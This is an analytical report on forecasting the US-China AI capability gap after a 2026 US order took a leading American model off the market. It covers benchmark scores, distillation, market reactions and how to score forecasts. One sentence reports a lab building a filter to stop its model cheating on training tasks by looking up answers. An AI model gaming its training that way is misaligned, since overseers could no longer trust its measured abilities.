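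Comparing the same two models on two versions of the tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On the July version, Opus 5 scored 61 and K3 scored 57. On a later version, they scored 51 and 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, so the gap between them grew from four points to seven. Changes to the tests may therefore explain several of the 15 points by which the national gap grew, but probably not most of them.

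Epoch's scores also suggest that the American frontier sped up. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11 or 12 points above Fable 5's score in the September data. Five months of progress at the usual rate would have added about six points. The two scores come from different snapshots, but Epoch's rescoring has usually moved a model by only a few points.

Jefferies' forecast would have looked wrong in July and right in November. Neither result is much of a test of its argument that export controls on Fable 5 would hold China back, because those controls ended on 30 June. The bank's other argument, about computing power, fits what happened in the autumn better.

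### Whether the shutdown caused any of this

#### GLM-5.2

Zhipu began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order. A lab could not have done any of the work described in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* in a day. Zhipu had trained the model on long tasks such as deep research and complex debugging, switched to a different reinforcement learning method because the attempts ran so long, and built a filter to stop the model from cheating by looking up answers.

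The order may have affected when Zhipu released the model. Interconnects calls a Saturday launch unusual and suspects that Zhipu wanted to exploit researchers' anger over Fable 5's hidden safeguards. Zhipu did use the shutdown in its marketing. Its co-founder Tang Jie announced that certain users would get the model at 5:21, which Thorbecke read as a jab referring to the time Anthropic said it received the order. If Zhipu did bring the launch forward, the gap between publicly released models narrowed a few days early, but the earlier date did not advance Zhipu's engineering.

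#### Kimi K3

Fable 5 was offline for about half of the 37 days between its launch and K3's. If Moonshot was collecting Fable 5's answers for post-training, it had only about half that time to do so.

Any harm from the suspension was too small to show. scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models about six months behind American ones in mid-July, and K3 was four to five months behind, slightly better than the trend. That doesn't mean the suspension helped, because customers who left Anthropic in June could not have funded a model that Moonshot released in July.

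K3's size is a more likely reason for its strength. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, against one trillion for Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6, and it scored 13 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot must have decided to train such a large model, and found the chips for it, well before June. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly credited much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks K3 is also "somewhat distilled", but Moonshot could have distilled older American models that remained available.

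#### The trend before June

Chinese labs were already catching up at about this speed. Lambert thought GLM-5.2 was the first open model to match Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. It came out 204 days (6.8 months) after Opus 4.5, close to the average lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models in earlier years.

scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, at least seven months before the order. Possible reasons include distillation, the relative ease of following a path others have found, and training aimed at the skills in that index. scaling01 also admits that the apparent acceleration could come from looking only at the two fastest Chinese labs, or from luck.

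#### Other American labs

Both Chinese and other American labs gained on Anthropic that summer. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six labs with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. Of the four labs that joined them, two were Chinese (Zhipu and Moonshot) and two were American (SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 scored 54, and Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51). OpenAI also narrowed its gap with Fable 5 from five points to one.

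These American companies lost access to Fable 5 when the Chinese ones did, but they had no shortage of advanced chips and gained nothing from foreign customers' distrust of American AI. Their progress makes it more likely that the companies trying to catch the leader all benefited from the same advances in training, or that several long-planned models happened to be ready at the same time. The comparison is rough, but it counts against any explanation that applies only to China.

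scaling01 suggests another way in which Washington may have affected the July gap. American labs were unsure what the government would let them release, so they may have held back stronger models that were already finished. scaling01 names Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 as likely examples and thinks nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had been on sale. If this is right, the order and the pressure on OpenAI did narrow the public gap, through models that customers had never seen. The underlying gap would have been wider than it looked. But scaling01 only presumes that the two models had finished training by July, and the delay to GPT-5.6, which is well documented, was over a week before K3 appeared.

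#### Later changes

The order is an even less likely cause of the wider gap in November. Fable 5 had been back for more than four months by then, so a lab that wanted to learn from it had plenty of time to make up the 18 lost days. American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation since August, which may have slowed Chinese labs' post-training. The November chip rule came too late to explain K3.1 Pro's score, because the model was already on sale that month. American labs also had more computing power and were getting more help from their own models.

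### Customers, share prices and allies

The evidence that the shutdown changed demand is better than the evidence that it changed capability, but it is still thin.

#### Usage

In the week that ended two days after the order, Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Gordon treats this as a lead they had already won, and most of that week came before the shutdown. Price is a simpler explanation than the shutdown. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek had announced in May that its 75% discount would be permanent, according to Thorbecke. OpenRouter's figures cover only the developers who use it, so they can't show whether large companies were switching.

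#### Share prices

Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% on Monday 15 June. Over the preceding weekend, the company had launched its best model and a leading competitor had been forced to withdraw one, so we can't tell how much each event contributed to the rise. The shares were already volatile, and by then they had gained more than 800% since their debut in January.

Other Chinese AI shares fell in the same weeks. Alibaba's shares dropped to a 16-month low after Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude, and Xiaomi's and Baidu's fell by more than 3%. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told Bloomberg that the accusation and the order together raised the risk of an American ban on Chinese models. Investors were evidently trying to guess which models governments would allow. In July, after K3's announcement, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according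 to DW.

#### Allied governments

Politicians in allied countries reacted strongly, but few proposed switching to China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country should learn the lesson and diversify. A French presidential candidate warned that a country that relies on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Sung Kim, founder of the Korean company Upstage, called for South Korea to become as self-reliant as it could. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would leave it just as dependent on the United States.

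Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The system sends each request to one of several publicly available models, so it can keep working if it loses any one of them. But it relies on American labs' models to reach the performance Sakana claims, and an order covering all those American models would leave it with much weaker ones.

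If these countries do diversify, Chinese companies will gain only part of the business that American companies lose. After an 18-day shutdown, that gain would probably be too small to change any lab's training plans.

### What June says about a longer restriction

Some of what happened in June should also happen in a longer shutdown. The leading model became unavailable to everyone within hours, although the order covered only foreigners. A Chinese lab launched a competing product the next day. Within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, so an order against one lab may well be followed by restrictions on others, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

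American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after 14 days, and everyone else had to wait for a technical fix that satisfied the government. Anthropic could supply that fix quickly because the dispute was about one way round its safeguards. A future restriction could easily last much longer if the dispute were about the model's underlying abilities, because there would be no quick fix.

The June 2026 suspension provides very little evidence about whether losing a teacher model slows rivals down. A shutdown shorter than about three months would produce no visible loss, whether distillation gives rivals two months of progress or nine. A longer shutdown would probably have to cover several American labs to produce a visible loss.

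Fable 5 was also unusually easy to do without. It had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built products around it and Chinese labs had had little time to work it into their training. A model withdrawn after six months would have many more dependent customers, who would have a stronger reason to move to a supplier that no government can cut off. Distillers would lose a source they used every day, but they would still have months of saved answers. We can't tell from the June suspension which of these effects would be largest.

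A shutdown in 2027 would also start from different conditions, because Chinese labs would probably have fewer chips with which to exploit it. If better defences had already reduced what these labs gain from distilling American models, they would also lose less when one disappeared.

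## Turn the estimate into a forecast and score it

A forecast about the gap is useful only if people can agree afterwards whether it came true. Many published forecasts fail this test, usually because they don't specify the index, the date or which models count.

### Write a question that can be settled

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, made this prediction for the following year: "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard." Under the criteria in the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a win on one narrow kind of task would not count, and the lead had to survive routine updates. But the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had reached first place in Arena's web-development ranking. According to the grading note, this was not an overall or lasting lead. Five of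 the ten predictions graded that year were marked "partial", which suggests that vague wording was a common problem.

In July 2026, a better wording would have been:

> On 1 October 2026, will a model from a lab headquartered in China have the highest score on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, counting only models that any customer can use that day?

K3 came third on that index when Moonshot announced it, so its success in web development would not have settled the question.

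The choice of index alone can decide the answer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a fixed scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so the gap on that index was already under four months. On Artificial Analysis's main index, however, the same model was 18 points behind Fable 5.2 in November.

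The question also has to name the index's version, because a revision to the index could change the answer to a question that depends on an exact score, even without any new model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) dates a new method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to 4 November. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how Epoch treats perfect benchmark scores. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale.

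Scoring the forecast also depends on someone running the tests. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* was a prediction market on results by the end of 2025. One trader thought DeepSeek could probably do it and saw no reason why Epoch wouldn't test an open model. But if Epoch hadn't, the market might have had no result to settle on, even if the model was capable. The ECI has a similar problem, because Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. A model released a week before the deadline may not have a score in time.

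Announced models can also make a forecast question ambiguous. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the new version of the Artificial Analysis index before customers could use it, as Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192*. It would count in a question about announced models but not in one about models on sale.

For a withdrawal at the start of 2027, a question about the public gap could read:

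> On 1 July 2027, will the best American model lead the best Chinese model by less than 4.7 points on the ECI?

It would need these terms:

- A lab's country is the location of its headquarters.
- A model counts if any customer can buy access to it or anyone can download it on 1 July. Withdrawn, partner-only and unreleased models don't count.
- The scores are those Epoch publishes on 15 July, using the method of 4 November 2026. This leaves two weeks to test late releases.
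- If Epoch has changed its method, the last scores under the old method decide the answer.

The limit of 4.7 points equals four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. It is set in points because a withdrawal may not change a gap measured by release dates.

The underlying gap needs a separate question that settles later, because labs keep their best models secret at first. scaling01 notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the company's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. They may have had a different version from the one launched. A question about what the labs had built by 1 July 2027 could settle a year later, to allow time for such dates to come out.

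### Set out the calculation

The estimate starts from the usual gap and makes three adjustments, all in months:

expected gap = usual gap − months lost to missing or late American models − months of American research lost + months of learning rivals lose

The first adjustment applies the runner-up rule while the model is off the market. It is zero if the question is about the underlying gap.

The second and third adjustments cover changes in what the labs can build, and should include only effects that will have reached finished models by the question's date. For example, research lost in March may not affect a finished model until autumn.

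The result is a single number, and turning it into a probability requires a range that covers ordinary variation between releases and errors in the scores. SPAR (2026) found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold between metrics, but if the question names one index, the range doesn't need to cover the others. SPAR also found that labs report scores five percentage points higher, on average, than independent testers do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. Comparing lab-reported scores for one country with independent scores for the other would therefore bias the gap.

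### A worked example

In this invented example, the US government orders the leading American model off the market on 1 January 2027 and lets it return on 1 April. What is the probability that the public gap will be under four months on 1 July?

Epoch's average of seven months since 2023 is the starting point. Past catch-up times have a standard deviation of 1.7 months. The error in a gap between two models adds another 2.1 months, if Epoch's ranges are typical. Treating the two as independent would give a combined standard deviation of 2.7 months:

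√(1.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.7

But the catch-up times come from the same uncertain scores, so the 1.7 months already include some of that error. The example uses 2.2 months, roughly halfway between the two figures.

In the first of three scenarios, weighted at 70%, the order affects one lab and the model returns on time. The lab loses a little research, Chinese labs lose a little learning, and the two effects cancel out.

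In the second case, which has a 20% weight, the government also makes every other American lab hold new models back for three extra months, and the rule is still in force in July. Chinese labs then have less to learn from, so they lose a month and a half, under the same assumptions as the earlier delay example.

The third scenario, with a 10% weight, adds a ban on using the strongest models for research while the order lasts. The ban delays American labs' progress by two months, but the models on sale by July reflect only one month of that delay.

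| Scenario | Weight | Missing or late models | American research lost | Rivals' lost learning | Expected gap | Chance of a gap under four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab affected | 70% | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 7.0 | 9% |
| All American releases late | 20% | −3 | 0 | +1.5 | 5.5 | 25% |
| Releases late and research limited | 10% | −3 | −1 | +1.5 | 4.5 | 41% |

The last column assumes that possible gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the first scenario, four months is three months below the expected gap, or 1.36 standard deviations, and 9% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the forecast:

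0.70 × 9% + 0.20 × 25% + 0.10 × 41% ≈ 15%

Without the order, the probability would be about 9%, so the order adds only six percentage points. The bell curve may slightly overstate the chance of a short gap, because Epoch's measure never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. But Kimi K3 came close in July 2026, so 9% isn't unreasonable.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Change | Probability |
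|---|---|---|
| Usual gap | 8 months or 6 months, instead of 7 | 7% or 27% |
| Rivals' lost learning | Doubled or none | 9% or 24% |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 or 2.7 months, instead of 2.2 | 10% or 19% |
| Weights of the two wider restrictions | Halved or increased by half | 12% or 18% |

The forecast depends most on the starting gap. A one-month error in that gap changes the forecast more than the entire effect of the order, and estimates for June 2026 ranged from six to eight months.

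Changing the index would affect the forecast even more. yaroslavvb puts the recent gap between open and closed models at about two to three and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index. If the forecast started from a three-month gap and nothing else changed, the probability would be 74%.

### A restriction of a year or more

Over a longer period, the answer depends mostly on whether the restriction also slows development. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead in what they have built, and a restriction covers all of them for a year. Suppose also that Chinese labs lose four months of learning, which is between the low and high estimates of what they gain from distillation. The last column uses a standard deviation of four months because the date is further away.

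| American development during the year | Progress lost | Underlying gap afterwards | Chance that it is under four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, with releases held back | 0 months | 13 months | 1% |
| Half speed | 6 months | 7 months | 23% |
| Stopped | 12 months | 1 month | 77% |

In the first case, if the public gap started at seven months and every American model came out a year late, the best model on sale would be Chinese, with a lead of about a month (7 − 12 + 4 = −1), even though the underlying gap had grown.

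The last row is relevant to Amodei's view that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In that row, the United States starts with a nine-month lead and loses 12 months of progress, but it stays slightly ahead because its rivals slow down as well. If its rivals lost less than three months, China would lead. The limit on a slowdown is therefore the lead plus whatever progress rivals lose as a result.

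### Forecasts already on record

#### Lennart Heim on parity in 2025

In April 2025 Lennart Heim, who led research on computing power at a RAND centre, predicted that China would likely match American model capabilities that year (Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*). He was wrong on the ECI, since no Chinese model in Epoch AI's December data had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

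The Brier score is a common way to grade such a forecast:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Heim said "likely" without giving a number. If he meant 70%, he scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%.

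His forecast could score better on another test. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. But that was two months before he made the forecast, so he presumably meant something more.

By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in Arena's ranking, 1,503 to 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web's description of the gap as 2.7% means little because the scale has no natural zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts xAI only eight points behind Anthropic, so withdrawing Anthropic's model would have changed the national gap very little.

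Heim's larger argument has held up better. He thought China could build a competitive model with less computing power but would struggle to run AI widely, and that chip controls might hurt more as training runs grew. The delays at Chinese labs in November 2026 fit that expectation.

Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) made a more cautious forecast a month after Heim. It estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. It forecast that they would sometimes beat US models in certain areas, but that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. K3's success in front-end coding fits the forecast of occasional wins, but the one about a lasting lead is still open.

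#### Elon Musk and Tang Jie on matching Fable 5

Musk estimated that China would match Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027. TechDefused's *The US restricted Fable 5 for security reasons* reported that Tang replied this was too long, but the Hindustan Times reported that the first quarter was Tang's own goal. A match in February would make Tang wrong under the first account and right under the second, so the two accounts need different scores.

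Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka found no closed model at that level before Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 within five months of Fable 5's release. By this measure, Musk was right about the deadline for a match, and Tang was right that it would take less time.

In September, Kimi K3 was still about five points short on the ECI, so the matter remained unsettled on that measure. In July, scaling01 projected that Z.ai, Tang's company, would reach 161 points, close to Fable 5's level, on 31 December, about a week after Moonshot. The 90% range for Z.ai runs from 24 October to 21 April. Past catch-up times also make a match likely by the end of March, 9.7 months after Fable 5's release, since no completed lag since late 2024 was longer than 9.4 months. The November chip rule is a reason to be less confident.

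#### Prediction markets and expert panels

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) comes closest to a forecast of the gap itself. Its 14 forecasters estimated how long a Chinese developer would take to match a Western one in training compute. Their median was 11.6 months, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. Forecasting closed in January 2025, and the question is due to resolve by 2030.

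The forecasters were probably too optimistic about China. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Twenty months later, no Chinese lab had released a model trained with more than 10²⁶. One may have trained such a model in secret, but the known lag is already longer than the forecasters thought likely. The capability gap was much shorter throughout, so a forecast of computing power is a poor substitute for a forecast of capability.

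Manifold's traders, who bet play money, did better on the American frontier. In April 2026, in the market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they gave a 73% chance that the year's highest ECI score would be at least 170. Their most likely range was 170 to 175, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, though a year-end release could still push the record higher. The market's rules let the person who settles it adjust the scores if their meaning changes. That is sensible, but the result could be disputed now that Epoch has a new method.

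The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, which covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres. None of those topics measures the gap between countries.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, the whole panel's range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's, so someone forecasting alone should probably widen their range by a similar factor. In the worked example, that would raise the standard deviation from 2.2 to 3.1 months and the probability from 15% to 22%.

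### Common errors

#### Treating a headline release as a trend

When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios announced that China had erased America's lead. Nathan Lambert cut his estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. His new range was close to K3's measured gap at release. But Mowshowitz pointed out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The score is therefore no reason to change a forecast based on that trend.

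A quiet period does not by itself show that China is falling behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed.

People can also exaggerate a change by comparing the top of one range with the bottom of the next. The British institute estimated the cyber lag at six to ten months, and later at four to seven. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, a technology executive described this as a fall from ten months to four, but the midpoints fell from eight months to five and a half, less than half as much. He also concluded that there would soon be no gap and called the decline exponential, although an exponential decline never reaches zero.

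#### Counting one cause twice

The November chip rule may delay Moonshot's next flagship. A forecaster who adds three months to the gap for the rule and another six for the delay counts the same chip shortage twice. It is safer to estimate the delay once and treat the rule as its explanation.

The usual seven-month gap already reflects whatever Chinese labs gained from distillation and rented American chips. Subtracting those gains again would make China look closer than it is, so the calculation should include only changes in them.

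#### Confusing market share with capability

Foreigners locked out of Fable 5 could switch to Z.ai, so TechDefused argued in June that the lockout had "redistributed" access to frontier AI. But being able to switch didn't make Z.ai's model as good as Fable 5.

Qian finds the same confusion about the resources that go into AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and Chinese labs are short of advanced chips to use it on. Some people still take the extra electricity as a sign that China will win. Qian makes a similar point about talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although the few who returned to lead Chinese labs are famous.

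#### Using a leaderboard without the leader

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online post from the spring of 2026, put the gap at under two months "when you don't count Mythos". Kimi K2.6 had scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. A reply put the gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. The post fairly compared two models on sale, but it was a poor basis for changing a forecast about what the countries could build.

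### Signs that should change a forecast

The most useful signs affect a specific input in the calculation.

| Sign | Input it affects | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A second American lab delays a release under government pressure | Missing or late models | Public gap narrows, underlying gap may not |
| An order stops American researchers from using their strongest models | American research lost | Both gaps narrow over several months |
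| Chinese labs get licences to keep renting overseas chips after February 2027 | Usual gap | Wider gap becomes less likely |
| A Chinese lab completes a flagship training run on Huawei chips | Usual gap | May narrow later |
| American defences against distillation hold for several months | Rivals' lost learning | Both gaps widen, but a later withdrawal matters less |
| A Chinese model scores well above its trend on private tests | Usual gap | Narrows |

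How far to revise the forecast depends on the new evidence. In the worked example, if the government had clearly delayed every American lab by three months, the first scenario would no longer apply. The other two would still be weighted two to one, and the probability would double to about 30%. But a rise in downloads of Chinese models or in Z.ai's share price should barely change it.

Chip supply deserves particular attention because it affects every Chinese lab. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. If a site of that size produced a model near the frontier, the assumed link between computing power and capability would need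 revising, as would most estimates based on it.

The next Chinese flagships will be another test. Before GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 is released, a forecaster should write down the range of scores that would be normal for it. Otherwise a strong result will look like proof that China is catching up, and a weak one like proof that the restrictions worked, even if it is within that range.

Forecasters should record each revised probability with its date and the reason for the change. It also helps to write two forecasts before the government decides on a restriction, one for the gap if it goes ahead and one for the gap if it doesn't. Only one of them can be scored, so the effect of the restriction, which is the difference between the two, remains an estimate even after the forecasts come due.
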